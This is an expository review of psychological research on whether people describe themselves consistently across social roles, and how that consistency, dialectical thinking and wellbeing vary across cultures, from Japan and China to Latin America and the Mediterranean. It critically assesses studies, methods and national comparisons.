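Church and his colleagues answered Baird's objection with data they had standardised within each person, rescaling each student's ratings to give every student the same average and spread. A student who uses only 3, 4 and 5 then no longer seems steady just because she uses so little of the scale. But rescaling doesn't change correlations, so the modest woman would still score zero. It therefore deals with differences in how people use the numbers but leaves open the part of Baird's objection about how highly they think of themselves.

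A better way to tell the two apart is to look at good and bad traits separately. Locke and colleagues describe two earlier studies that did this, Locke (2006) and Gage, Coker and Jobson (2015). In both, wellbeing was higher among people who consistently denied having bad traits and lower among people who consistently admitted to them. If consistency itself improved wellbeing, a man who calls himself lazy at home, at work and among friends should benefit from it, but these results suggest he is worse off for it.

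Gage and her colleagues also compared British people with East Asians who had lived in Britain for less than five years. The East Asians were less likely to say they had good traits in every situation, as the usual account would predict, but more likely to say they had bad traits in every situation. If they saw themselves as less consistent in general, they would have been less likely to say either, so the results suggest that the groups differ in how favourably they describe themselves.

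### Feeling well and living well

Psychologists distinguish hedonic wellbeing (feeling good and being satisfied) from eudaimonic wellbeing (living with meaning, growth and purpose). In *Relating Self-Concept Consistency to Hedonic and Eudaimonic Well-Being in Eight Cultures*, Church, Katigbak and colleagues (2014) measured both among students in the United States, Australia, Mexico, Venezuela, the Philippines, Malaysia, China and Japan. The students rated their traits in various roles and again later, so the researchers could measure short-term stability as well as consistency across roles.

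In all eight countries, students who were more consistent across roles had fewer unpleasant feelings (negative affect) and scored higher on emotional stability, the trait of being calm and not easily upset. The same was true of students whose ratings were more stable over time. Locke and colleagues, summarising the study, report that the link with negative affect did not differ significantly between countries.

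Consistency and stability predicted eudaimonic wellbeing (meaning, growth and purpose) more reliably in the individualist countries than in the collectivist ones, although the Chinese results only partly fitted this pattern. But in China and Japan, as elsewhere, inconsistent people reported more unpleasant feelings than consistent people did.

One possible reason is that some widely used measures of eudaimonic wellbeing include autonomy, such as holding to one's own opinions when others disagree. An American who has learned that a person of character is the same everywhere may feel that she is living well partly because she is consistent. A Japanese student with the same ratings may never have thought a good life requires consistency. If so, the cultural difference lies partly in what people admire, which would help explain why it does not appear for fear and sadness.

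Church and his colleagues concluded that the link between inconsistency across roles and negative affect has a universal basis in temperament. A person who is easily upset may be tense with her parents, relaxed with her oldest friend and miserable in front of a teacher, and will describe herself differently in each role. Her changeable self-descriptions would then reflect her temperament rather than cause her distress.

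Literature reviews tend to draw the cultural contrast more broadly than the eight-country study supports. Du (2020), in the Chinese-language review *The relationship between self-concept consistency and well-being*, concludes that consistency strongly promotes wellbeing among Westerners but only weakly among people in the East, and attributes the difference to individualism, independent self-construals and less dialectical thinking in the West. The eight-country results agree with this conclusion for eudaimonic wellbeing but not for negative affect. Correlations also cannot establish that consistency promotes wellbeing.

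*The divided self and psychological (mal) adjustment* (Bleidorn and Ködding, 2013) provides the broadest numerical evidence, combining the results of 54 samples from more than fifty years of research. Overall, people who saw themselves differently in different settings were less well adjusted, and this link was stronger in samples from more individualistic cultures. Because the analysis covers many samples, its result does not depend on one group of Korean or Japanese students. But cultures that differ in individualism also differ in wealth, language and habits of answering questionnaires, any of which might affect the strength of the link. Combining studies also cannot correct a flaw they share, which would be a problem if the original measures did not separate consistency from a good opinion of oneself.

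### Why is consistency lower in Japan?

Most explanations of the Japanese figures were first proposed for East Asia as a whole, but the evidence from the rest of Asia does not support them well. Locke and colleagues counted seven studies that compared Western countries with China or Southeast Asia. Four found no difference in consistency, two found less in the Asian country and one found more in China. But all three studies that included Korea or Japan found less consistency there than elsewhere.

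*Self-Concept Consistency and Short-Term Stability in Eight Cultures* (Church, Alvarez and colleagues, 2012) compares three explanations for why people in Japan might be less consistent: they have interdependent self-construals, they think dialectically, or their culture is "tight", meaning it has strong norms and punishes people for breaking them. The researchers collected ratings from 1,384 students in the same eight countries as the later study of wellbeing, and most of the students outside Venezuela repeated the ratings a month afterwards. People in every country were substantially consistent. The differences between countries mainly involved Japan, and dialectical thinking accounted for part of them, while self-construals and tightness did not.

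This favours dialecticism over its rivals, but the results for China are mixed, unlike those for Japan. Psychologists derived the theory of dialecticism from Chinese thought, so Chinese students should vary across roles at least as much as Japanese students. In this study, however, they were about as consistent as students in Australia, Mexico and the United States. Helen Boucher compared Chinese and American students at about the same time and found the Chinese students slightly less consistent, a difference that dialecticism accounted for.

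The repeated ratings also tested whether people who vary across roles do so in a regular way. English and Chen (2007), in *Culture and Self-Concept Stability*, found that Asian Americans described themselves less consistently across relationships than European Americans did, but that their descriptions within any one relationship were just as stable over time. Someone might be reserved with her parents and talkative with her friends, both this month and next. English and Chen described such a self in "if-then" terms (if she is with her parents, then she is reserved). Church and his colleagues found moderately stable patterns of this kind in their samples too. Someone with low consistency across roles, such as a Japanese student with a correlation of 0.4, can therefore still have a settled and predictable idea of what she is like.

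Locke and colleagues proposed that earlier studies had partly been measuring agreement with social norms. Most people think they should be kind and not lazy, whoever they are with. If they describe themselves that way, their ratings will agree across roles without reflecting anything particular to them. In Naomi's table, removing the row for "lazy" lowers her average correlation from 0.42 to −0.27. Much of her apparent sameness came from saying in each role that she isn't lazy, as nearly everyone does.

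Norms can therefore make people more consistent, although psychologists had often assumed the opposite. In an example from the article, a student has an algebra problem to solve. Alone in her room, she might sit, pace, curse at the book or find something else to do. She is more likely to sit and work whether she is with friends or her professor, because similar norms apply in both settings.

To separate these influences, Locke and colleagues asked 1,882 undergraduates in nine countries which traits they expressed in four social situations, and what they believed other people approved of in each. They could then calculate several things that earlier researchers had run together:

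- how similar a student's beliefs about approved behaviour were from one situation to another;
- how closely the traits she reported matched those beliefs;
- how consistent she remained after the researchers removed the influence of those beliefs;
- how consistently she differed from the average student.

The last two adjustments together left something close to what Maria's friends would mean by her personality. Maria has this kind of consistency if she is more outspoken than most students both at home and at university, and not because people expect it of her.

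Japan again had low overall consistency, entirely because the traits Japanese students reported matched their beliefs about approved behaviour less closely than elsewhere. After the researchers removed the effect of norms, robust individual consistency remained in all nine countries, including Japan.

This is nearly the reverse of the familiar view that Japanese people vary because they adapt so faithfully to each situation. If that were the reason, their reported traits should have matched the norms unusually well, and the norms should have differed a great deal between situations. The result fits better with Locke's 2006 suggestion that people in East Asia praise themselves less. A student who believes she ought to be cheerful with everyone, and modestly reports that she is only moderately cheerful, will show a poor match between norm and trait. But she may also be reporting accurately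 that she falls short, and a questionnaire can't distinguish these possibilities when it relies on her own report of both the norm and the trait.

Dialecticism explains these results less well than it explained the 2012 results. Locke and colleagues reasoned that people who accept change and contradiction should feel free to vary in the traits that make them individuals, but should be no less influenced by norms. Dialecticism should therefore lower the individual consistency that remained after the adjustments, but the Japanese shortfall was in the match with norms. The earlier finding may still hold as a correlation. People who score high on the Dialectical Self Scale may also rate themselves less favourably, in which case the scale could account statistically for some of the Japanese difference even if dialectical beliefs did not cause it.

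### Differences within one country

Comparisons of people in the same country avoid some of these difficulties, because the participants usually answer in one language and live under similar conditions. Cross, Gore and Morris (2003), in *The Relational-Interdependent Self-Construal, Self-Concept Consistency, and Well-Being*, studied Americans who differed in how far they defined themselves through close relationships. Consistency across relationships was less closely linked to wellbeing among those who strongly defined themselves this way than among those who did not. In this respect, Americans who define themselves through close relationships may resemble Suh's Koreans more than they resemble other Americans.

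Pilarska (2014), in *Self-Construal as a Mediator Between Identity Structure and Subjective Well-Being*, found something similar with a wider set of measures, including how coherent people felt their identity to be. Among people with a mainly independent self-construal, those with a more coherent identity were more satisfied with life and had more pleasant and fewer unpleasant feelings. Among people with a mainly interdependent self-construal, coherence had no significant link with any of these. Because a correlation can be significant in one group and not the other without the groups differing significantly, Pilarska also compared the groups directly. The correlation between coherence and life satisfaction did differ significantly between them. These findings are indirect support, since feeling that one's identity is coherent is not the same as rating oneself similarly in several roles.

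In 2011, English and Chen studied Asian Americans and European Americans again, this time asking how authentic they felt, meaning how much they felt like their real selves, and how good their relationships were. European Americans who varied more across roles felt less authentic and had poorer relationships, but Asian Americans who varied more did not. In both groups, though, people whose descriptions of themselves within a single relationship changed over time felt less authentic and had poorer relationships. Naomi could probably be quiet with her parents for years and still feel genuine, especially if she grew up expecting people to behave differently with their elders. In either culture, she would be more likely to feel false if she were quiet with them one month and loud the next for no reason that she or they could see.

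These findings lend some support to the idea that the contrast between countries has something to do with how people understand themselves. They are also evidence against treating it as a fixed property of nations. Consistency matters less for some Americans too, and a Korean with a strongly independent view of herself might care about it a good deal.

### What could connect inconsistency and distress?

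These correlations don't show that inconsistency harms anyone. It might, for instance if keeping up a different manner in every setting exhausts a person or makes her feel that nobody knows her. But the same correlations would appear if distress made people inconsistent. *The Divided Self* (Donahue, Robins, Roberts and John, 1993) used data on women from their college years into middle age. Those who saw themselves most differently across roles in their fifties had already been less well adjusted as young adults. That is hard to explain if the inconsistency came first, though the women may already have been inconsistent in their twenties, when nobody had measured it.

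Uncertainty about what one is like may produce both variation across roles and low wellbeing. People who are unsure will probably give different answers for different roles, and may also be unhappy for reasons connected with their uncertainty. *The Divided Self Revisited* (Bigler et al., 2001) measured both cross-role variation and self-concept clarity, which is how clear and confident people are about what they are like. In the first study, 133 college students completed questionnaires on self-esteem, purpose in life, depression, anxiety and several other aspects of adjustment. After cross-role variation was taken into account, clarity explained a further 9 to 33 per cent of the differences between students, depending on the measure. A second study extended the findings to psychiatric inpatients. Variation across roles may still have an effect of its own, but earlier researchers who measured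 only variation could easily have credited it with some of the effect of being unsure.

Clarity would also help explain the cultural findings. In a country where people expect a person to differ between home and work, someone can vary a great deal and still be clear about who they are. Where people expect a person to be the same everywhere, those who vary may include more who are confused about themselves. Variation would then correlate more strongly with distress there, even if it caused no distress in either country.

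The roles themselves are another possible cause of both inconsistency and lower wellbeing. In their eight-country study of consistency, Church and colleagues asked how well each role met three needs that some psychologists consider universal: acting by choice, feeling capable and feeling close to others. In every country, differences in how well roles met these needs accounted for part of the variation in people's traits across roles. A student might be outgoing where she feels close to people, and hardworking where she feels capable. Someone with one satisfying role and one miserable one would then describe herself inconsistently and be less happy than someone with two satisfying roles, but her unhappiness would come from the miserable role rather than the inconsistency. If she is quiet at home because her parents criticise everything she says, talking more at dinner would make her more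 consistent but might well make the evenings worse.

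## Is it good for people to accept their own contradictions?

Suppose Naomi thinks she is both outgoing and shy, and sees nothing odd in that. Her cousin Ken thinks the same about himself, but suspects that one of the two is an act and worries about which. Both see the same contradiction in themselves, but only Naomi accepts it. Psychologists have asked whether an outlook like hers is good for people. On average, people who see themselves as contradictory and changeable report lower wellbeing, even in China. But accepting change may still help people whose identity does change.

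Both things can be true at once. Suppose a psychologist scores people's wellbeing out of 10 and gets these averages, which are invented:

| | Steady identity | Changing identity |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts contradiction and change | 6 | 6 |
| Rejects contradiction and change | 8 | 5 |

To find out whether accepting contradiction softens the effects of inconsistency, a researcher has to measure acceptance and inconsistency separately. If the four groups are the same size, people who accept contradiction average 6 and people who reject it average 6.5, which makes acceptance look slightly harmful. But the scores of people who reject contradiction drop three points when their identity changes, while the scores of people who accept it stay the same.

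The Dialectical Self Scale (DSS), which most of these researchers used, makes this question hard to answer. Ken could agree as readily as Naomi that he sometimes believes two things that contradict each other. A high score may mean that someone is at ease with their contradictions, or only that they have noticed a lot of them.

### Dialecticism and self-esteem

In 2004, Spencer-Rodgers and her colleagues published four studies of why people in many East Asian cultures report lower self-esteem and wellbeing than Westerners. In the first, mainland Chinese and Asian American participants gave more ambivalent (both favourable and unfavourable) answers to a standard self-esteem questionnaire than participants from Western groups did. The second found the same difference in descriptions that people wrote in their own words. The Asian Americans were more ambivalent than Latino and African Americans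 as well as European Americans (Zhang, Noels and colleagues, 2017, *Self-consistency in Bicultural Persons*), so belonging to a minority is a poor explanation for the difference.

In the third study, scores on the Dialectical Self Scale (DSS) mediated the cultural differences in self-esteem and wellbeing. In the fourth, the researchers primed dialecticism by bringing it to participants' minds before measuring how they felt. Greater dialecticism went with lower adjustment.

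The more dialectical participants had lower well-being scores, and their outlook helped to explain the difference. This is evidence against the idea that tolerating contradiction protects people. The priming study matters most, because national differences in wealth, schooling or language cannot explain a change that a researcher produces in a single session.

It is less clear what the priming changed. A short exercise cannot make a participant's friendships or job worse, but it might lower her mood or affect what she thinks of when she answers. Someone who has just been thinking that everything has two sides will probably remember her failings along with her strengths, which will lower her score even if she is as content as before.

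### Do the questionnaires assume consistency?

Spencer-Rodgers and her colleagues thought their results also had implications for how psychologists define and measure self-esteem and wellbeing. If a questionnaire counts consistency as part of wellbeing, people with contradictory self-views will score lower even if they are no worse off.

The arithmetic of self-esteem scores supports this. Suppose a questionnaire has five favourable statements and five unfavourable ones, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researcher reverses the answers to the unfavourable statements, so that a 4 becomes a 2, and averages all ten. If Naomi answers 4 throughout, because she thinks she has real strengths and real faults, her average is 3. Someone who answers 4 to the favourable statements and 2 to the unfavourable ones averages 4. Naomi rates her strengths just as highly, but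 her score is a point lower because she also admits her faults.

Anyone who agrees equally with both kinds of statement scores exactly 3, however strongly she agrees, and would appear to have low self-esteem in North America, where most people score above the midpoint. *Explaining self-esteem differences between Chinese and North Americans* (2008) makes the related argument that the lower East Asian scores may come from a dialectical view of the self rather than a lack of need to think well of oneself.

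The argument is weaker for other measures. People can report how often they felt hopeless last month without weighing their good qualities against their bad ones. They might still answer moderately out of habit, since response styles affect these questionnaires too, but the problem would then be how they use the scale, not a hidden assumption about the self.

One way to test the argument is to look at another outlook that encourages seeing both sides. If ordinary wellbeing questionnaires penalise this, people with that outlook should also score badly.

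### Balancing opposites

Zhongyong, often translated as "the doctrine of the mean", is a Confucian ideal of avoiding extremes and adjusting to circumstances to stay in harmony with them. *Holding the Middle and Achieving Harmony* (Lyu and Wei, 2025) combined 84 studies of Zhongyong thinking and mental health. Many of the studies reported several correlations from the same participants, so a simple average would count those people more than once. Lyu and Wei therefore used a three-level analysis, which separates chance error, differences between results within a study, and differences between studies.

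| | Participants | Average correlation with Zhongyong thinking | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mental health, such as life satisfaction | 35,410 | 0.24 | 0.20 to 0.29 |
| Negative mental health, such as depression | 35,596 | −0.21 | −0.26 to −0.17 |

People who endorsed Zhongyong thinking thus had higher wellbeing on average, the opposite of the usual result for the DSS. The correlation of 0.24 is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, someone in the upper half for Zhongyong thinking has about a 58 per cent chance of being in the upper half for wellbeing. Lyu and Wei cite another Chinese meta-analysis that found a stronger correlation, 0.40, between self-efficacy (confidence in one's own abilities) and positive mental health.

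They suspect the measures are partly to blame, since most were developed in the West and Zhongyong aims at calm and balance rather than maximum happiness. But if that were the reason, Zhongyong thinking should correlate more strongly with peace of mind, a measure from Chinese psychology, than with life satisfaction, and the two correlations did not differ significantly. Correlations ranged from 0.17 for life satisfaction to 0.34 for wellbeing at work.

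These results count against a broad version of the measurement argument, in which people who value seeing both sides automatically score low on ordinary questionnaires. Someone who agrees with both favourable and unfavourable statements about herself may still score lower on a self-esteem scale for doing so. The results don't rule this out, because Zhongyong thinking does not require her to agree with both.

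The Zhongyong findings also have weaknesses. Almost anyone would like to agree with "When discussing opinions, I consider conflicting viewpoints", and people who describe themselves as sensible may also describe themselves as content. One scale reduces this problem by making participants choose between two statements, such as "Anything taken to excess usually backfires" and a claim that everything is either good or bad. Its correlation with positive mental health was 0.18, compared with 0.36 for a scale without forced choices. However, the difference was no longer significant once Lyu and Wei controlled for the kind of wellbeing each study measured. In one test, they also found possible signs of publication bias in the results for negative mental health, but unpublished studies, which supplied 65 per cent of those results, gave similar figures to published ones.

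The correlations cannot establish that Zhongyong thinking improves health. Lyu and Wei mention two controlled studies in which training in it reduced depressive symptoms. These studies are better evidence of causation, although training may also help people by giving them company or practice in calming down.

Balancing opposites also differs from leaving them unreconciled. One DSS item describes someone who often agrees with both sides of an argument, and she may still agree with both when she has to act. In the version of Zhongyong that many of these studies measured, a person considers the different views and then chooses an action that takes account of her own interests and the group's. If Naomi and her parents disagreed about how often she should visit, she could listen to everyone, take both sides into account, and settle the matter by visiting every second Sunday.

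Lyu and Wei also distinguish "A yet B" from "both A and B", following a Chinese scholar named Pang. A teacher who is gentle yet strict in the same lesson fits "A yet B", while Naomi, who is quiet or loud as suits the company, fits "both A and B". Existing scales mainly cover "A yet B", so the 84 studies provide much more evidence about moderation than about living with opposite traits.

Another questionnaire measures how often people practise Zhongyong, for example by reflecting on an event afterwards. Scores for such reflection had almost no correlation with negative mental health (−0.01). Lyu and Wei suggest that in people who have not yet learned to find a balance, this reflection may work like rumination, the habit of going over one's troubles repeatedly. If they are right, weighing opposites helps people only once they have learned to find that balance.

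### People with two cultures

People who belong to two cultures often have to deal with opposites of this kind. Chen, Benet-Martínez and colleagues (2013), in *The Role of Dialectical Self and Bicultural Identity Integration in Psychological Adjustment*, measured how well such people felt their two cultural identities fitted together, which psychologists call bicultural identity integration. Their five studies covered 213 Hong Kong Chinese, 239 mainland Chinese, another 173 Hong Kong Chinese followed for four weeks, 67 recent immigrants from the mainland and 153 Filipino domestic workers in Hong Kong. Overall, people with more integrated identities were better adjusted, and those with a more dialectical view of themselves were less well adjusted.

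Chen and colleagues concluded that tolerance for contradiction harms wellbeing. Most of their participants were Chinese, so the results count against the view that contradiction is harmless where the culture accepts it. But tolerance may not have caused the harm. Participants who scored high on tolerance may have had more contradictions to tolerate, or unhappiness may have made them feel changeable. The study also covered only four weeks, which is a short time for finding out whether the tolerance or the unhappiness came first.

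Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern among bicultural Canadians. In the first of their four studies, 81 Chinese Canadian students rated themselves on 40 traits, once as they were with a close friend of Chinese heritage and once as they were with a close friend of European heritage. Students who felt that their identity blended both cultures gave more similar ratings (a correlation of 0.31). Those who felt more conflict between the cultures tended to give less similar ratings, but this correlation, −0.18, was too weak to distinguish from zero in a group of that size. In the other three studies, people with a more integrated identity were less dialectical in their beliefs, and these beliefs mediated the link between integration and self-consistency.

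The researchers' explanation is that people who integrate two identities have to notice that the two might conflict and find a way to fit them together, while people who merely accept the conflict can leave it as it is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the cause and effect might be reversed, since people who expect less contradiction may find it easier to see their two cultures as one whole.

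People with zhongyong thinking or an integrated identity have worked out how the opposites fit together, but someone can score high on the DSS without having done so. This could be why the first two are associated with higher wellbeing and high DSS scores with lower wellbeing. That is only a guess from separate studies, and giving all three questionnaires to the same people would be a better test.

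### When identity changes with the company

Research on multiracial people comes closest to testing whether acceptance reduces the effects of changes in the self. Someone with an Asian parent and a White parent may feel more Asian among Asian friends, or when speaking an Asian language, and may identify differently at twenty and at fifty. According to *Dialecticism and the future self in cultural contexts* (2018), a more changeable racial identity predicted lower wellbeing only among people with less dialectical views of themselves, meaning those who were less likely to expect change and inconsistency in themselves.

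This pattern matches the invented table and fits the finding that dialectical people are worse off on average. It also avoids part of the problem with the DSS, because changes in racial identity are measured separately. But racial identity differs from a trait in that multiracial people face pressure from strangers and official forms to give one answer. A dialectical outlook may help mainly by making that pressure easier to dismiss. It might help Ken less, since his only pressure comes from himself.

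Acceptance could also help by letting people feel authentic while they vary. Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues (1997), in *Trait Self and True Self*, asked college students about their traits in different roles and how authentic they felt in each. Consistency across roles and feeling authentic independently predicted wellbeing. A student who varied a good deal could therefore still feel authentic and benefit from that feeling. This fits English and Chen's finding that Asian American participants' sense of authenticity did not depend on how much they varied across relationships.

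Whether it is good for people to accept their own contradictions also depends on how others react. *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit* describes research in which British, Australian and German participants considered a self that changes with its surroundings to be less of a true self. It also reports that people who switch between two cultures' ways of behaving seem less authentic in Western settings. Someone who is comfortable switching may still lose friends who think she is putting on an act.

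### Changing over several years

*Culture Is Associated With the Experience of Long-Term Self-Concept Changes* (Haas and vanDellen, 2020) compared adults who had rated themselves twice on 30 adjectives, such as "talkative". The 630 Japanese participants, from the Tokyo area, gave their second ratings about four years after the first, and the 3,731 Americans about nine years after. Americans whose ratings had changed more, in whatever direction, had lower wellbeing than their earlier answers would predict. They also reported less support and more strain in their families. Japanese participants whose ratings had changed more did not tend to be worse off.

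Because the Americans had more time to change, Haas and vanDellen multiplied all the American changes by 4/9. The average change per adjective was then 0.48 points in Japan and 0.20 in the United States. Without the adjustment, the American average was 0.46, so the adjustment produced nearly all of the difference. The adjustment assumes that change builds up steadily, but some apparent change is only wavering. Someone who can't decide whether to rate himself 2 or 3 for "talkative" may switch after a week as easily as after nine years.

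The adjustment can also exaggerate the link between change and wellbeing. If a two-point change goes with a certain fall in wellbeing, but a researcher records the change as 0.9 points, the fall per recorded point more than doubles. Putting each country's scores on its own scale would prevent this, but Haas and vanDellen seem to have used one scale for both countries, since their margins of error are about as wide for the Americans as for the Japanese, although the American sample was six times as large.

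The last column of the table roughly corrects the results on the direction of change by multiplying the published American figures by 4/9 to undo the adjustment. Higher numbers mean a closer link between coming to see oneself more favourably and higher wellbeing.

| Measure | Japan | United States, published | United States, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant feelings | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
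| Few unpleasant feelings | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Eudaimonic wellbeing | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Family closeness | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

After the correction, the countries hardly differ in life satisfaction or family closeness. The American figures for feelings and eudaimonic wellbeing are still at least twice the Japanese ones, so some cultural difference may remain. Even this is uncertain, because the adjectives mostly failed tests of whether they work the same way in both countries.

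The Americans who fared worst had come to see themselves less favourably, especially as less assertive or less conscientious. Those who had come to see themselves more favourably gained little. Haas and vanDellen suggest that American culture discourages change of any kind, so that disapproval cancels out the benefit of improving. But their analysis includes no measure of whether participants minded having changed, and some of the decline may have a simpler cause. A man who loses his job may be miserable about it and come to see himself as less confident and less hardworking, without caring that he used to describe himself differently.

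## Is this a difference between East and West?

This is only partly a difference between East and West. Most researchers have compared one or two East Asian countries with the United States or Canada, and such a comparison cannot show which side is unusual. If Koreans describe themselves in more contradictory ways than Americans do, either group, or both, may be unusual. In two larger projects that cover much more of the world, East Asians are at one end of the range and Latin Americans are at or near the other, with most English-speaking countries in between.

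### Twenty-eight countries

*The Dialectical Self Around the World* (Julie Spencer-Rodgers and five co-authors, January 2026) gathered 139 studies that had used the Dialectical Self Scale (DSS), with 23,629 participants in 28 countries. It combined the results from each country into a national score and looked for country characteristics associated with high scores. *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* (Setionago, 2026) reports that South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong ranked highest, and several Latin American and European countries ranked much lower. According to UC Santa Barbara, many English-speaking countries scored closer to the middle of the scale, while Venezuela, Guatemala and Colombia were among the low scorers.

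On average, Colombians reject the idea that they are contradictory and changeable more firmly than people in most English-speaking countries do. Psychologists looking for a contrast with Korean students would find a sharper one in Colombia than in the United States.

The researchers also found no relation between national scores and collectivism. This makes sense if both ends of the ranking are collectivist. *Outside the "Cultural Binary"* (2022) reports that Latin American societies hold collectivist values at least as strongly as the Confucian societies of East Asia. With only 28 countries, a correlation must exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak link. It would probably have detected a strong one, which counts against treating dialecticism as part of collectivism.

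The exact order of the countries is less reliable. The 139 studies average about five per country, but many countries had only one or a few. Most participants were university students in cities, and few were from Africa or South Asia. The researchers warned against reading the scores as a definitive ranking. Spencer-Rodgers helped create the scale, and her co-author Kaiping Peng helped create the theory behind it, so an independent replication would be useful.

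The score also combines three measures that need not rise and fall together. *Of Mice and Culture* lists the parts of the DSS as tolerance for contradiction, change in a person's beliefs about herself over time, and change in her behaviour from one situation to another. Naomi would probably score high on all three, but other people might score high on only one, so two countries could have the same average for different reasons.

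Some evidence also suggests that the questions do not work the same way everywhere. *Reducing Negative Attitudes Toward Immigrants in Russia and Taiwan* tested all 32 items in both places and kept ten, dropping those that caused problems. If only ten items work in both places, averages of all 32 across 28 countries are rough measures. The gap between East Asia and Latin America may well be real despite this, but small differences between countries ranked next to each other probably mean nothing.

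### Buddhism and rice

Countries with stronger Buddhist traditions and a history of rice farming tended to have higher scores, while globalisation, economic development and education were only weakly linked to them. The link with Buddhism is easy to explain, since Buddhism teaches that everything changes, but the link with rice is less direct. Paddy farmers have to cooperate because they share water and need a great deal of labour at planting and harvest, and this habit may outlast the farming. That would explain why people value their neighbours more clearly than why they are comfortable being both outgoing and shy. If rice worked mainly by making people collectivist, the national scores should have risen with collectivism, but they did not.

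Neither correlation is strong evidence of a cause. The five highest-ranking societies are neighbours that have influenced one another for many centuries, so almost any feature they share and other countries lack will correlate with dialecticism. All five have a history of writing with Chinese characters, for example, and this would very likely correlate strongly with dialecticism too.

Comparisons within one country avoid much of this problem. *Rice Farming and Culture* examines China, where people around the Yangtze River and to the south have farmed rice for over a thousand years, while people to the north have farmed wheat and millet for even longer. India has a similar divide. If rice farming makes people more dialectical, southern Chinese students should score higher on the DSS than northern ones, even though they live under the same government and attend similar schools.

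Whatever its original cause, the greater tolerance of self-inconsistency among East Asians does not depend on living in East Asia. UC Santa Barbara reports that Asian Americans and Asian Canadians score higher than other ethnic groups in their countries. Parents may pass on the outlook, or belonging to two cultures may encourage it.

### Fifty-five cultural groups

The DSS mixes several kinds of inconsistency, so it is a poor guide to cross-role consistency alone. *Beyond the 'east-west' dichotomy* is a better one. Vivian Vignoles and a large international team surveyed 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. One of the seven dimensions they measured ran from consistency to variability. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how well they were described by statements such as "You behave the same way at home and in public" and "You see yourself differently in different social environments".

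The team took more care over response styles than most earlier researchers had. They included some statements that described a consistent person and others that described a variable one, and they adjusted for each person's general tendency to agree. Their instructions encouraged participants to compare the statements with one another rather than compare themselves with other people. Otherwise a Japanese woman who varied a good deal might have called herself consistent because her friends varied more.

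In the table, zero is the average of the six regions, and higher scores mean more consistency. The unit is the standard deviation among cultural groups. The other columns give the most and least consistent groups in each region, with their ranks among the 55.

| Region | Score | Most consistent group | Least consistent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 0.85 | Chile, majority population (1st) | Southern Brazil (31st) |
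| Middle East | 0.76 | Turkey, Alevi minority (2nd) | Oman (44th) |
| Eastern Europe | −0.19 | Eastern Germany (13th) | Russians in Moscow (52nd) |
| West | −0.22 | Rural Italy (12th) | Urban United Kingdom (51st) |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −0.41 | Ethiopian highlands (3rd) | Bafut people, Cameroon (53rd) |
| Southern and eastern Asia | −0.79 | Thailand (10th) | Mainland Japan (55th) |

Western groups were significantly less consistent than Latin American ones but did not differ significantly from Asian ones. No Western group ranked among the ten most consistent. The sample from Colorado came 24th, while Hispanic people in Miami, whom the researchers counted as Latin American, came seventh. Swedes (50th) and urban Britons (51st) described themselves as less consistent than both Chinese samples (45th and 49th).

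Much of Asia's low score comes from Japan, whose two groups ranked lowest. On the scale used to score individual groups, the nine Asian groups average −0.30 and the 14 Western groups −0.08. Without the two Japanese groups, the Asian average rises to −0.11, almost the same as the Western one. This agrees with the smaller studies of students, in which Japan was usually the exception and Mexico, Malaysia and the Philippines were about as consistent as the United States. Vignoles and his colleagues called it "highly problematic" to treat Japan as typical of Asia.

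The ranks of individual groups are less reliable than the regional pattern. Many of the local researchers recruited through friends, students or community groups, and some samples were small, with 101 people in Sweden and 71 in Thailand. Region accounted for only a third of the variation between groups, and groups from the same country sometimes ranked far apart. In Ethiopia, highlanders came third and city dwellers 35th. In Spain, the rural sample came 17th and the urban one 43rd.

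### Religion and the consistent self

Vignoles and his colleagues found no significant link between individualism and consistency across cultures (the correlation was −0.15), though more individualist cultures should have scored higher if consistency were part of Western individualism. They found no significant link with economic development either. Religious heritage, meaning the main religious tradition of a group whether or not its members still believe, predicted consistency better. After adjusting for economic development, groups with a Catholic or Muslim heritage were the most consistent (both 0.73). Orthodox groups scored −0.18, Protestant groups −0.42 and Buddhist groups −0.87. Protestant groups differed significantly from Catholic and Muslim ones but not from Buddhist ones.

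The same divide appears within the West. Five of the six Western Catholic groups, from Belgium, Italy and Spain, scored above zero on the group scale, while six of the seven Protestant groups scored below it. The researchers had tentatively expected Protestant groups to have the most independent selves in every respect, including consistency. They suggested afterwards that Catholic and Muslim traditions both tie salvation to a person's deeds, which would make it important to behave the same way everywhere. They offered this as speculation, and their survey had no questions about whether or why people valued consistency.

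The Buddhist result is less clear than its low average suggests. It rests on six groups, two from Japan, two from China, one from Singapore and one from Thailand. The researchers counted the Chinese samples as Buddhist partly because they had no separate category for Chinese folk religion. Thailand, the most thoroughly Buddhist of these countries and a major rice producer, ranked tenth of 55. So neither Buddhism nor rice farming reliably makes people describe themselves differently in different company, though either might still encourage contradictory self-views.

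### Latin America and the Mediterranean

Markus and Kitayama's theory predicts variable selves in Latin America and much of southern Europe. But Latin American adults in the 55-group survey were consistent, and they put about as much emphasis as Western adults on being different from others and expressing their feelings. *Outside the "Cultural Binary"* summarises the pattern as collectivist values combined with an independent self. A Colombian might give up a great deal for her family and still expect to be recognisably the same person at home, at work and in the street.

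The article offers several historical explanations. Latin Americans more often herded animals than grew rice, and herders can work alone. Settlers on a frontier had to rely on themselves. The region also has a Catholic heritage, a mixture of peoples, fairly loose social norms, and more freedom than East Asia to choose and leave relationships. A person who often deals with strangers may need to show quickly who she is and stick to it, whereas someone who spends her life among the same people can let them learn how she behaves in each setting. These explanations are plausible, but it is hard to tell which ones matter when there are so many and so few societies to compare.

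The survey found a similar mixture around the Mediterranean. The two Turkish groups came second and fourth, Muslims in West Beirut ninth, and the two Italian groups 12th and 14th, though Egyptians (26th) and urban Spaniards (43rd) were nearer the middle or below it. Middle Eastern participants combined self-reliance and consistency with a strong sense of connection to others. Vignoles and his colleagues related this to honour, which depends both on a person's own toughness and on her reputation. Where reputation matters this much, rivals can gossip about someone who behaves differently at home and in public. Consistency can therefore serve a social purpose without expressing a belief that each person is a separate whole.

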